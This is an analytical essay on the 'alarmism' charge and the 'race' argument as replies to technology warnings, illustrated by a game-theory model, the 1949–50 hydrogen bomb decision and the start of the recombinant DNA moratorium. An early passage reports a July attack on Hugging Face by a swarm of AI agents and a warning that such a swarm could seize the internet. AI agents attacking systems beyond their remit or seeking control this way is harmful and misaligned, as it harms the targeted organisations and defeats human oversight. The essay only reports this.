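# How people respond to warnings about powerful technologies: calling the warner a "nervous Nellie", or racing ahead because "someone will build it anyway"

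## The two responses and the arguments inside them

People who warn that a new technology could do great harm often hear one of two replies. The alarmism charge is that nobody needs to act on the warning, because the warner is timid, mistaken, sensational or self-interested. The race argument is that somebody will build the technology whatever we do, so we should build it first. Each reply has sometimes been right. Both appeared in the debate among American officials and scientists over the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and 1950, and again in later disputes over genetic engineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

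Both responses appeared in a recent exchange. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking for slower development of AI. He cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors and an attack that July on another AI company, Hugging Face, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves). He feared that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Two days later, President Trump answered on social media (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and said that there was a conspiracy against AI and that "the only one that is happy about it is China".

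*Nuclear-level catastrophe* (dw2, 2023), by the futurist David Wood, sorts the reactions he had seen to warnings about AI into denial, sabotage, trust and hustle. Sabotage means stopping development everywhere, by force or by paying the best researchers to do nothing. Trust is the hope that humanity and its machines will turn out well, and hustle, Wood's own choice, is working fast to improve the odds of a good outcome. Calling the warner an alarmist falls mostly under denial. The race argument is not on his list, although Wood shares one of its premises, since he doubts that anyone could shut down all the research.

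### The alarmism charge

An American might call the warner a "nervous Nellie". The phrase means a timid worrier and has no special connection with technology. According to Merriam-Webster's *Was 'nervous Nellie' a Real Person?*, it was rare until the 1920s, when it became the nickname of Frank Kellogg, a senator and later secretary of state whose caution exasperated his colleagues.

Lyndon Johnson used "nervous Nellies" against critics of the Vietnam War. Speaking to Chicago Democrats on May 17, 1966, he predicted that there would be "some nervous Nellies", and others who would "break ranks under the strain" and turn on their leaders and their country. Time's *the war quarrels later* reported that this all but accused dissenters of being unpatriotic. When a journalist raised that reading four days later, Johnson said he "had no such feeling" (*The President's News Conference*, 1966). The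 phrase describes the critics as nervous without addressing whether they were right about the war.

Someone who calls a warning alarmist may be claiming any of four things: that past alarms were false, that the evidence is missing, that the warner gains from the fear, or that the warner is timid by temperament. People tend to mix these claims. The commentator Pitcher (2026) makes three of them in one short column, *AI alarmism is all too human*: that the history of technology is full of apocalyptic warnings, that scare stories bring the AI industry attention and investment, and that the present mood is part hysteria. The claims need to be separated because they bear on the truth of a warning in very different ways.

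A lack of evidence bears directly on whether a warning is right. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* reports an interview in which Andrew Ng, who helped launch the research group Google Brain, called fears of extinction "much more science fiction than science", while granting that AI brings real cybersecurity threats. If he is right about the evidence, the warning fails on its merits, whoever gave it. But a new kind of catastrophe leaves no record before it happens, so the evidence has to come from mechanisms and near misses. dw2 quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point about nuclear safety, that an engineer may ask what happens if a reactor's molten sodium meets the water in the turbines without waiting for the explosion. Amodei offered this kind of evidence when he pointed to the July attack. A critic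 can reply that an attack on one company is a long way from the seizure of the internet, which at least engages with the warning.

The record of past alarms is also evidence about whether a new warning is true, though weaker evidence. If most warnings of a certain type came to nothing, a new one of that type starts with a low probability of being right. But that probability can depend on which warnings are counted as the same type. Trump compared the fear of AI to warnings about climate change, which he had earlier dismissed despite the scientific evidence, according to the AFP report in RTL Today, *Truth Social posts* (2026). Because that evidence supports the climate warnings, they don't belong on a list of false alarms. Other warnings look false afterwards because people acted on them and prevented the harm, and finding out how many requires checking the historical record.

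It can make sense to act on warnings even if most of them turn out to be false alarms. Suppose only one warning in twenty comes true. Taking precautions against all twenty is still worthwhile if the precautions work and the harm in the one real case is more than twenty times the burden of a single precaution. dw2 makes a related point by supposing a one-in-ten chance of an AI catastrophe within fifteen years. People who agree on that probability can still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

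The warner's motives are a weaker ground for dismissing a warning. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's council of science advisers, told the AI companies to stop pretending that their wish to slow down was purely altruistic, since they faced massive liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Asianet Newsable also reported the investor Steve Eisman's theory that the companies have no lasting advantage over competitors and want a crisis that will bring regulation to protect them. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Eisman and Trump can hardly both be right about whether regulation would serve the companies' interest. And if interest discredits a speaker, it also discredits some who dismiss the danger, such as Jensen Huang, who has described the risks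 as overblown and runs Nvidia, which sells the chips.

A warner's motive matters when the public cannot check the warning. Sacks touched on this when he wrote that he could not see what the companies saw in their laboratories. Outsiders who cannot inspect an unreleased model have to rely on the warner's word, so it is reasonable to ask what the warner stands to gain. Motive matters much less once the evidence is public.

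Temperament works the same way, as an invented example shows. Suppose a listener puts the chance of a danger at 10% before hearing any warning. A calm observer would give a warning in 90% of the cases where the danger is real and in 10% of the cases where it is not, so that person's warning should raise the listener's estimate to 50%. A nervous observer would also warn in 90% of the real cases, but in 80% of the harmless ones as well, so that person's warning should raise the estimate only to about 11%. It is therefore fair to discount a nervous Nellie's warning, but doing so cannot push the estimate below the original 10%. People who make the alarmism charge often talk as if they had shown that there is no danger.

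People who dismiss warnings can also be called fearful. dw2 suspects that much of the loud denial he met online came from people who found extinction too dreadful to think about. That may well be so, but their fear has as little to do with whether they are right as a warner's nervousness does.

### The race argument

A person who makes the race argument can grant the warner everything about the danger. Written out, it has four premises:

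1. The technology is feasible.
2. A rival will build it.
3. Restraint by one side changes nothing.
4. Being second is worse than the danger.

People who argue that someone will build the technology anyway conclude that we should build it first. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made a short version of this argument the day after Amodei's essay appeared. In remarks that WYSO carried, he said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", and that this would threaten every American. He did not call the danger a hoax, and he wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer.

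Without the premise about being second, the other premises support only resignation. Someone who believes the technology is coming regardless might build shelters or defences, or do nothing. To justify racing to build it, they must also claim that a rival having it would be worse than the hazard itself.

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), rejects racing but gives one of the fuller statements of the case for it. The paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. According to the paper, those who would race assume that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it gives a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough to dominate the world), that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other actor is racing or likely to. Supporters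 of racing add that safety research depends on having advanced models to study. This is a serious point in favour of speed, and the warner has to answer it, because if it is true, slowing down also delays safety research and achieves less than it appears to.

The premise that restraint changes nothing is the most open to doubt, because it is easy to confuse with the premise that a rival will build the technology. A rival may be building it faster because we are building it too, in which case our restraint would make a difference. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke the race it fears. They may be misreading China, but any forecast of what a rival will build has to account for how the rival responds to what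 we do.

Treating a technology as inevitable is what scholars call technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt to it. During the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal said of the experts who wanted a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of the hearings, traces his conclusion to a "logic of inevitability". It compares his comment to a remark by Michael Rothschild, who thought capitalism inevitable, that being for or against a natural phenomenon wastes time and mental energy. Blumenthal may only have meant that a pause didn't have enough votes, but in that case his prediction was partly about what he and other senators would choose to do.

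People who warn about a technology can be determinists too. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. One is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity. Another is by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed AI up. The third is from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms to marginalised groups. The paper finds that all three treat the future as fixed. Andreessen rejects determinism in theory, but on the paper's reading he treats progress through free markets as the only possible path. The sample is one text per camp, and the label seems too strong for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which predicts disaster unless governments install an off switch and so assumes that they could install one. The race argument is only partly determinist, because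 it treats the technology's arrival as inevitable but assumes that who gets it first is entirely up to us.

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman sorted the arguments that opponents of reform had used since the French Revolution into three types: futility, perversity and jeopardy. He later described futility in The American Prospect as the claim that attempts at social engineering cannot alter the natural order of things. Perversity is the claim that they backfire, and jeopardy is the claim that they endanger older gains. "Someone will build it anyway" is a futility argument, and "Restraint only helps China" is a perversity argument. The two contradict each other, because if our restraint changed nothing, it could not give anyone the lead. The consistent version is the narrower claim that restraint fails to stop the technology but does change who owns it.

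Hirschman also criticised warners. He advised reformers to stop claiming that disaster will follow unless the public adopts their programme, which he called a kind of blackmail, and to stop claiming that history is on their side. He thought both claims appeal to anxiety and fear and bypass judgment. This advice contains much of the charge of alarmism. But Hirschman was thinking of imaginary disasters, and warners and their critics disagree about whether a given disaster is imaginary.

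### A game with two players

The core of the race argument can be expressed as a simple mathematical game. Two rivals, either countries or companies, each choose between racing and pacing. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for us, and the rival's numbers are the mirror image.

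| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We pace | 6 | 1 |
| We race, if there is no serious danger | 8 | 3 |
| We race, if the danger is real and shared | 5 | 3 |

In the first case, there is no serious danger. If the rival paces, racing gets us 8 and pacing gets us 6. If the rival races, racing gets us 3 and pacing gets us 1. Racing is better by two points whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 3 each, when both could have had 6 by pacing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use one, with different numbers in the same order, to represent how advocates of racing see the world. Trust doesn't help, because even a player certain that the rival would pace does better by racing.

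Now suppose that the danger is real and that whoever rushes is exposed to it along with everyone else. The lone racer still wins the lead, but the prize comes with a fair chance of losing control of it, so its value drops from 8 to 5. Against a rival who paces, pacing is now better, 6 to 5. Against a rival who races, racing is still better, 3 to 1. The right choice depends on what we expect. Let p be the chance that the rival paces:

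- Pacing is worth 6p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 5p.
- Racing is worth 5p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 2p.

Pacing comes out ahead when 3p is greater than 2, that is, when the chance that the rival also paces exceeds 2/3.

Most people are unsure whether the danger is real, and the calculation can include that doubt. If d is the probability that the danger is real, the lone racer gets 8 − 3d on average, and by the same algebra pacing is better when d times p exceeds 2/3. This treats the two probabilities as independent, though in practice evidence that convinces us may also convince the rival. Someone who is 90% sure of the danger and 80% sure the rival will pace should pace too, since the product is 0.72. Someone who thinks the danger is only 60% likely should race even if the rival is certain to pace. So although the argument for racing seems not to require any view of the warning, it depends on how seriously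 one takes it.

The exact threshold means little, because the numbers are made up. If the danger also lowers the value of a race between both sides from 3 to 2, a player sure of the danger needs only an even chance that the rival will pace to justify pacing too. If it lowers that value to 1, any chance is enough, because coming second is then no worse than a dangerous race. The extreme case is the view in the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* mentions with some scorn. If they are right, a player gains nothing by racing in any square of the table.

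Other changes favor racing. With several rivals, one defector may be enough to break the arrangement. If four rivals each have an independent 90% chance of pacing, all four will pace only about 66% of the time, just under the threshold. This seems to me the best reason for pessimism about pacing, and it doesn't assume that any rival acts in bad faith.

Trust can come from habit or from inspection. Inspection is most useful when the danger is real, because a player who can see whether its rival is pacing or racing then does best by doing the same. Inspecting AI is hard because, as Rendall and colleagues note, it can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and a rival could race in secret. Amodei's essay included one partial remedy, which is to have outside evaluators work inside the AI companies and report on incidents and safety practices.

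A government that announces it will race whatever happens gives its rival a strong reason to race too, because the rival is also basing its decision on what it expects the other side to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible. They add that deterrence and offers of cooperation can change what the opponent does.

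### Using both replies at once

Taken literally, the two responses conflict, since there is no danger according to the first and there may be a grave, unavoidable one according to the second. Trump gave both in a day, but he was not necessarily contradicting himself. A speaker can use the race argument as a fallback, claiming that the danger is imaginary and that even if it were real, stopping would only help China. Lawyers often argue this way. A speaker can also believe that AI is powerful enough to determine which country leads the world and still easy enough to control, though that combination of beliefs needs a defence and seldom gets one.

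The game suggests why the two responses work so well together. The charge of alarmism lowers the listener's estimate of the danger, and the race argument lowers their estimate of the chance that the rival will hold back. Pacing is the better choice only when the product of these two probabilities is high, so a little doubt about each can have the same effect as a lot of doubt about one. A listener who is 80% sure of the danger and 80% sure that the rival will hold back gets a product of 0.64 and should race, although either doubt alone would have left pacing ahead. Experiments would have to test whether talk of inevitability moves opinion in this way.

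A speaker's reaction to an offer of verified limits on both sides would show which reply they are relying on. Someone who believes in the danger and races only out of fear of the rival should want the deal if the inspections are good enough. But a speaker who thinks the danger is a hoax has little reason to sign, even with good inspections, because the limits would restrict their side without protecting it from anything they believe is real.

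## The hydrogen bomb decision, 1949 to 1950

Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bombs were among the first to warn of a nuclear arms race. On June 11, 1945, five weeks before the first test, seven researchers at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory signed a memorandum for the Secretary of War, now known as the Franck Report after their chairman, the physicist James Franck. They argued that secrecy could not protect an American monopoly for long, since Soviet scientists could retrace the work within a few years. They also thought that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would set off an arms race and spoil the chances of international control. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to the world over a desert or a barren island before using it on Japan.

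Gordon Arneson, the recording secretary of the Secretary's advisory committee, recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the committee quickly dropped the demonstration because its members thought an explosion over empty ground would not be shocking enough. The hope of international control lasted a little longer. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international agency own and run every dangerous nuclear facility in the world. The Soviets refused to let inspectors in and offered a ban with no inspection at all. Arneson spent two years on those talks and became convinced they were futile.

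The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Herbert York points out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that this was four years and six weeks after the first American test, and that most American atomic scientists had predicted four or five years. Officials in Washington were still astonished. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, had expected the Soviets to need twenty years.

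### The committee's advice

Most of the responses that officials considered were more of what they already had: more uranium, more atomic bombs, and more ways to deliver them. The physicist Edward Teller instead wanted a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, and had pressed for one for years. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms such as uranium. In the Super, an atomic bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Deuterium is cheap and a designer can keep adding more of it, so the explosion has no natural upper limit.

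The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, put the question to its nine scientific advisers. Their chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Eight of them met in Washington on October 29 and 30, while the ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. Seaborg had signed the Franck Report, but he wrote to Oppenheimer before the meeting that he deplored the prospect and still could not conclude that the country should hold back.

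The eight members of the General Advisory Committee (1949) who were present all opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, even though they gave a determined programme a better than even chance of producing one within five years. They warned, however, that only a full test would show whether a design worked.

They expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs and to damage 20 to 100 times the area. The area grows more slowly than the energy because the radius of blast damage rises roughly with the cube root of the energy, so the area rises with the two-thirds power. A bomb with 1,000 times the energy damages about 100 times the area, so 100 of the smaller bombs, well spread out, could damage as much. This mattered to the argument because the United States already had a growing stock of the smaller bombs.

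The eight disagreed over what the United States should promise. Oppenheimer, James Conant, Lee DuBridge, Hartley Rowe, Cyril Smith and Oliver Buckley signed the majority annex, which called for an unconditional commitment not to build the weapon. They wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed the minority annex. They used stronger language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States to pair its renunciation with an invitation to other nations to make the same pledge.

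Neither group proposed disarmament. In the same report, the committee recommended new studies of how to produce more bomb material, battlefield atomic weapons, and reactors to supply neutrons. It also backed the "booster", in which a little fusion fuel makes an ordinary atomic bomb burn more efficiently. York stresses this part of the advice because critics later portrayed Oppenheimer and his colleagues as enemies of nuclear weapons in general. The committee also asked the government to declassify enough about the Super for the president to explain his policy to the public.

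The majority argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from building a hydrogen bomb. If they ever used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with "our large stock of atomic bombs" as with a hydrogen bomb of its own. The majority accepted that a rival might well build the weapon, but denied that coming second would be a disaster. This directly answers the race argument without depending on the Soviets to follow an American example of restraint.

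### The replies

The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against building the hydrogen bomb "at this time", according to their memorandum to Truman, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). The chairman, David Lilienthal, who voted with the majority, thought Americans already put too much faith in atomic weapons. Henry Smyth, a physicist also in the majority, added that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The two in the minority, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to build the bomb if that failed. Dean objected to publicly renouncing the bomb because that would give the Soviets a potential monopoly.

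Strauss wrote to Truman on his own account on November 25, this time leaving out the approach to Moscow. His *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Strauss, 1949) set out most of the race argument as numbered premises: the weapon was probably feasible, the Soviets could build it and might be well along, and "a government of atheists" was unlikely to refrain on moral grounds. He argued that if the United States alone gave up the bomb, the Soviets could easily end up as its only owners. He also appealed to a historic American policy of never being less well armed than anyone else, citing the naval ratios of the 1920s as an example. The example fits poorly, because those ratios came from a treaty in which the great powers agreed to limit their battleships.

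Two days earlier, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) had argued that sole Soviet possession of the Super would be "intolerable" and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. They gave no reason to think the American atomic stockpile would fail to deter the Soviets from using one. They had more to say about cost. The committee had been unsure whether the Super would be cheaper than atomic bombs for the same area of damage, but the Joint Chiefs expected the largest Supers to make better use of scarce ore.

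None of these men called the danger imaginary. Strauss agreed that the bomb was horrible to contemplate, and the Joint Chiefs held that military considerations outweighed the moral objections. The commissioners had told Truman that perhaps ten Supers might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but Strauss reported that newer studies put the number at many hundreds. His correction was fair and useful, but the worry about radioactivity was still sound. Minutes of the General Advisory Committee from 1954 record a test that yielded 14 megatons when its designers had expected 2 to 8, and that caused very serious fallout problems. This was evidently the Bravo shot, which contaminated inhabited islands and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

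Opponents of the bomb were more often called naive. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, listened to Oppenheimer for an hour and a half and told his staff that he hadn't understood a thing Oppenheimer said. Arneson recalled him asking, "How can you expect a paranoid adversary to disarm by example?" George Kennan, the State Department's best-known expert on the Soviet Union, agreed with the committee. Acheson told him that if he persisted he should resign, put on a monk's habit and stand on a street corner with a tin cup, announcing the end of the world.

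The taunt about the monk is a nearly pure example of the "nervous Nellie" response, and it did not address anything Kennan had said about Soviet behaviour. The question about disarming by example was a better objection, though it applied to only part of the committee's case. The majority hoped that American restraint would set an example, but they based their argument about safety on the stockpile.

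Some critics blamed the hydrogen bomb's slow progress on a lack of nerve. According to Time's *The Atom*, the superbomb had languished because nobody in America could mobilise the "intellectual and moral energy" to pursue it. In a passage of his memoirs reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Teller similarly complained that moral support after Hiroshima from men of Oppenheimer's stature would have saved the country four years. That would put the first hydrogen bomb in late 1948.

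Teller was partly right about neglect. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) attributes slow progress partly to "insufficient manpower". But the laboratory's scientists were also waiting for faster computers, and in August 1950 they still could not say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did not find a workable design until 1951. More enthusiasm in 1945 might have led to it sooner, but four years sooner seems a lot to claim.

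### Truman's order

Pressure on Truman grew over the winter. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the commission, describes a "military-Congressional alliance" behind the bomb. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, kept pushing for it, and another senator let the secret slip in public.

On January 31, 1950, Truman met Acheson, Lilienthal and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, the three advisers he had asked for a recommendation. Historians often reduce the meeting to a short exchange. Truman asks, "Can the Russians do it?" His advisers say yes, and he answers that there is then no choice. The usual source for these words is Arneson's recollection in an article published in 1969, 19 years after the meeting, so the exact wording is uncertain.

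The substance of the advisers' answer is better supported. All five commissioners, including the three who opposed the bomb, had told Truman in November that the Soviets could probably develop one in about the same time as the Americans. If he did ask the question, both sides agreed on the answer. They disagreed about whether a Soviet Super would put the United States in much more danger and whether American conduct would affect how soon the Soviets had one, and the Soviets' ability to build it doesn't settle either question.

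In a letter filed as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, Truman (1950) directed the Atomic Energy Commission only to determine whether the hydrogen bomb was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Department of Defense. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said that he had told the commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

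On the same day, he ordered the review of strategy that produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. The officials who recommended that review asked whether a programme to test the bomb's feasibility would prejudge the larger decisions that would follow a successful test. They were right to ask, because only a full-scale explosion could prove the bomb feasible, and anyone who produced one would already have done most of the work of building the weapon.

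There had been almost no public debate before the announcement. A week after it, NZPA's *Hydrogen Bomb* relayed Newsweek's argument for racing ahead, which was that if the Russians gained atomic supremacy, "and by default at that", nothing would stop their conquests. Nearly forty years later Arneson (1990), in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview*, still argued that "if we didn't do it, certainly the Russians would". He added the British, the French and maybe even Pakistan to the list. He also said that he, Acheson and their two closest colleagues on the question had never needed to persuade one another, because they all thought there was no real choice.

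### How the race came out

A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton that of a million tons.

| Date | Test | Yield | Kind of bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 1952 | Mike (US) | 10 megatons | First true superbomb, with liquid fuel |
| November 1952 | King (US) | 500 kilotons | Fission only |
| August 12, 1953 | Joe 4 (Soviet) | A few hundred kilotons | Fission, with a small amount of fusion fuel |
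| March 1, 1954 | Bravo (US) | 15 megatons | Superbomb that an aircraft could carry once adapted |
| November 22, 1955 | First Soviet superbomb | About 1.6 megatons | Superbomb dropped from an aircraft |

Most of these figures are York's. He dated the last test to November 23 and put its yield at "a few megatons", but he was writing before Russian sources became available. Unlike some accounts, York does not treat Joe 4 as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, because its design could not be scaled up without limit, and its yield was probably a little smaller than that of King, which used no fusion.

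The bomb's advocates were right that the Soviet Union was building one too. York finds that both governments gave the work high priority at about the same time, between late 1949 and early 1950, after some years of study. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who became the best-known designer of the Soviet bomb and later a dissident, had joined the effort in 1948.

The Joint Chiefs' claim that coming second would be "intolerable" looks weaker. The Soviet Union came second and lived for three years with an American monopoly on true superbombs, while also having far fewer atomic bombs, and it did not give in. This is the closest thing to a test of the claim, but it doesn't prove that the United States would have been equally safe with the positions reversed, since Stalin might have exploited a monopoly more ruthlessly than Truman and Eisenhower did.

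York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He made his argument in *Scientific American* and developed it in his book *The Advisors* (1976). He assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and that the United States would have kept improving its fission bombs, as the committee wanted.

In York's "worst plausible" world, the Soviets still test Joe 4 in August 1953 and a superbomb in 1955, as they actually did. American analysts see at once that Joe 4 is partly thermonuclear, and the government starts a crash programme, with better computers than in 1950, three more years of theory and the results of the booster tests. York estimated that the United States would have had its own superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956, within months of the Soviets. A lead of a few months would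 have mattered little, because turning a prototype into a large stockpile takes years and the Americans had the greater production capacity. They would also have had King, and by the two-thirds rule Mike could damage only about seven times as large an area.

York thought it more probable that, without the Mike test, the Soviets would not have had a superbomb until 1957 or 1958. He argued that the test spurred them on by showing that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues to that design. In the best case, to which he gave much less than an even chance, the delay would have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were both more interested in arms limits than their predecessors, could agree to stop. He thought the chance of such an agreement justified some small risk.

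Parts of York's argument are open to question. Teller and Ulam had their decisive idea during the final calculations for a 1951 test called George, which York himself describes as a response to the first Soviet bomb. If the government had renounced the Super, it might never have ordered George, and the idea might have come later than York allowed, even with better computers. It is also doubtful that Mike's fallout gave the Soviets clues. Sakharov writes in his memoirs that he and a colleague gathered fresh snow to look for traces of the explosion, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. It is harder to dismiss the claim that knowing Mike had worked spurred the Soviets on.

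### Whether Stalin would have held back

Sakharov's memoirs also provide the strongest evidence against the hope that both sides would have held back. He believed that Stalin and Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, already understood what the new weapon could do and that nothing would have dissuaded them from building it. He thought they would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of weakness and stupidity, and would have kept going either way, to avoid being tricked or to exploit the American mistake.

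He was a young physicist at the time and not one of Stalin's advisers. But he knew the programme from inside, and by the time he gave this judgement he had no wish to flatter either government. His judgement also fits the Soviet record on inspection. However, the Soviet government ordered work on a hydrogen bomb on February 26, 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. The timing suggests that the announcement may have influenced Moscow a little more than he allowed, by hurrying a project that the Soviets clearly already had in mind.

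If Sakharov was right, neither the majority's example nor the minority's pledge would have swayed Stalin. York's argument about security would still hold, because he had already assumed that the Soviets would carry on. In the two-player game, Sakharov's evidence concerns how likely the rival was to pace, whereas York and the committee were arguing about how badly a player does by pacing alone.

The New York Review of Books notes that neither government ever asked the other about forgoing the hydrogen bomb, so Stalin's willingness was never tested. Even Dean, who was prepared to build the bomb, had wanted to ask first. Asking in secret would have risked little and caused little delay, and a refusal would have strengthened the case for going ahead.

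### A ban without inspectors

Fermi and Rabi thought that their pledge could work "even without control machinery", because nobody could be confident that a superbomb would work without exploding one, and other countries could detect the explosion from a distance. A promise not to build the weapon would therefore amount in practice to a promise not to test it, and would need no inspectors on Soviet soil. All five commissioners, including Strauss, also believed that the United States would detect a first Soviet test.

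They had good grounds for it. American aircraft had picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet atomic test of 1949, which was only about a five-hundredth the size of Mike. Oppenheimer and the other experts who examined the evidence thought it unmistakable, but Arneson recalled that the Secretary of Defense preferred to believe that a plant had blown up.

Such a ban would have had two weaknesses. It would have permitted ordinary atomic tests, and a bomb like Joe 4, with a modest amount of fusion fuel, falls near the line between permitted and banned. The Soviets would have wondered in the same way whether the American booster was allowed. The more serious weakness is that other countries could detect a violation only after the test, when the violator already had a working design. York's worst case is in effect an estimate of that head start, which he put at a few months in testing and very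 little in usable weapons.

In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, urged the State Department to seek a ban on thermonuclear tests before the Mike test, but the government went ahead with it on schedule.

### What the advice cost Oppenheimer

In November 1953 William Borden, who had been McMahon's chief aide and an early champion of the hydrogen bomb, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The government suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance the next month. The Atomic Energy Commission, which Strauss by then chaired, brought the charges against him. Most concerned his Communist friends and relatives before and during the war. The last accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb in 1949, of continuing to oppose it after Truman had made it national policy, and of discouraging other scientists from working on it.

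A three-man board heard the case against Oppenheimer in April and May 1954. Bush told its members that the charges could be read as putting a man on trial for his opinions. Teller testified that he would feel safer if the country's vital interests were in other hands. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing". York also reports a persistent suspicion that Oppenheimer had exaggerated the technical difficulties to support his moral objections. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with the committee's estimate of a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years.

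On June 29 the commissioners upheld the result by four votes to one. Smyth, who had opposed the Super in 1949, dissented. The majority said they were not judging Oppenheimer's advice on the bomb. They relied instead on his associations and on "defects" of character. They had some evidence, since he had admitted lying to security officers during the war about an approach on behalf of the Soviets.

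Oppenheimer's warning was not the only reason he lost his clearance. Conant had signed the same annex and was serving as the senior American official in West Germany. Rabi had signed the harsher one and had succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the advisory committee. But the others had no past like Oppenheimer's for an opponent to use. The authorities had already known about his for years when they cleared him in 1947, and it is doubtful that anyone would have reopened it without the quarrel over the Super. He never worked for the government again. In 1963 the commission gave him its Fermi Award, and in December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision on the ground that the process had been unfair.

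## Recombinant DNA: the moratorium and its critics, 1974 to 1980

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them, usually so that a bacterium will copy the result. The scientists who first did this feared that such a bacterium could carry genes for cancer, toxins or antibiotic resistance out of the laboratory and into people.

In July 1974 eleven American researchers asked their colleagues around the world to stop the most worrying recombinant DNA experiments, and their colleagues did. Unlike the physicists who opposed the hydrogen bomb, who had needed to persuade a president, the biologists could stop the work themselves because the experiments were their own.

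### The Berg letter

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to put its DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan in June 1971 at a course on Long Island, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, rang Berg to object. Pollack feared the experiment might cause cancer in people (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*). Berg was indignant, but he asked other scientists what they thought and then put off that part of the work.

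Some reassuring evidence about the virus already existed. SV40 had contaminated early batches of polio vaccine, and the available evidence on the several million recipients suggested no change in their cancer rates. About 100 researchers reviewed this evidence in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They found no proof that any of the viruses they worked with caused human cancer, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson later directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research.

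Meanwhile the technique was getting easier. A newly isolated enzyme cut DNA so that the loose ends stuck to any other DNA cut the same way, and in 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used it to put new combinations of genes into *E. coli*. Berg said their method "made it possible for anybody to do anything" (Distillations, *An Absolute Good?*, 2025). Scientists began telephoning him for materials, and he found that some had not thought about the hazards. A few wanted to do the kind of tumour virus experiment he had given up.

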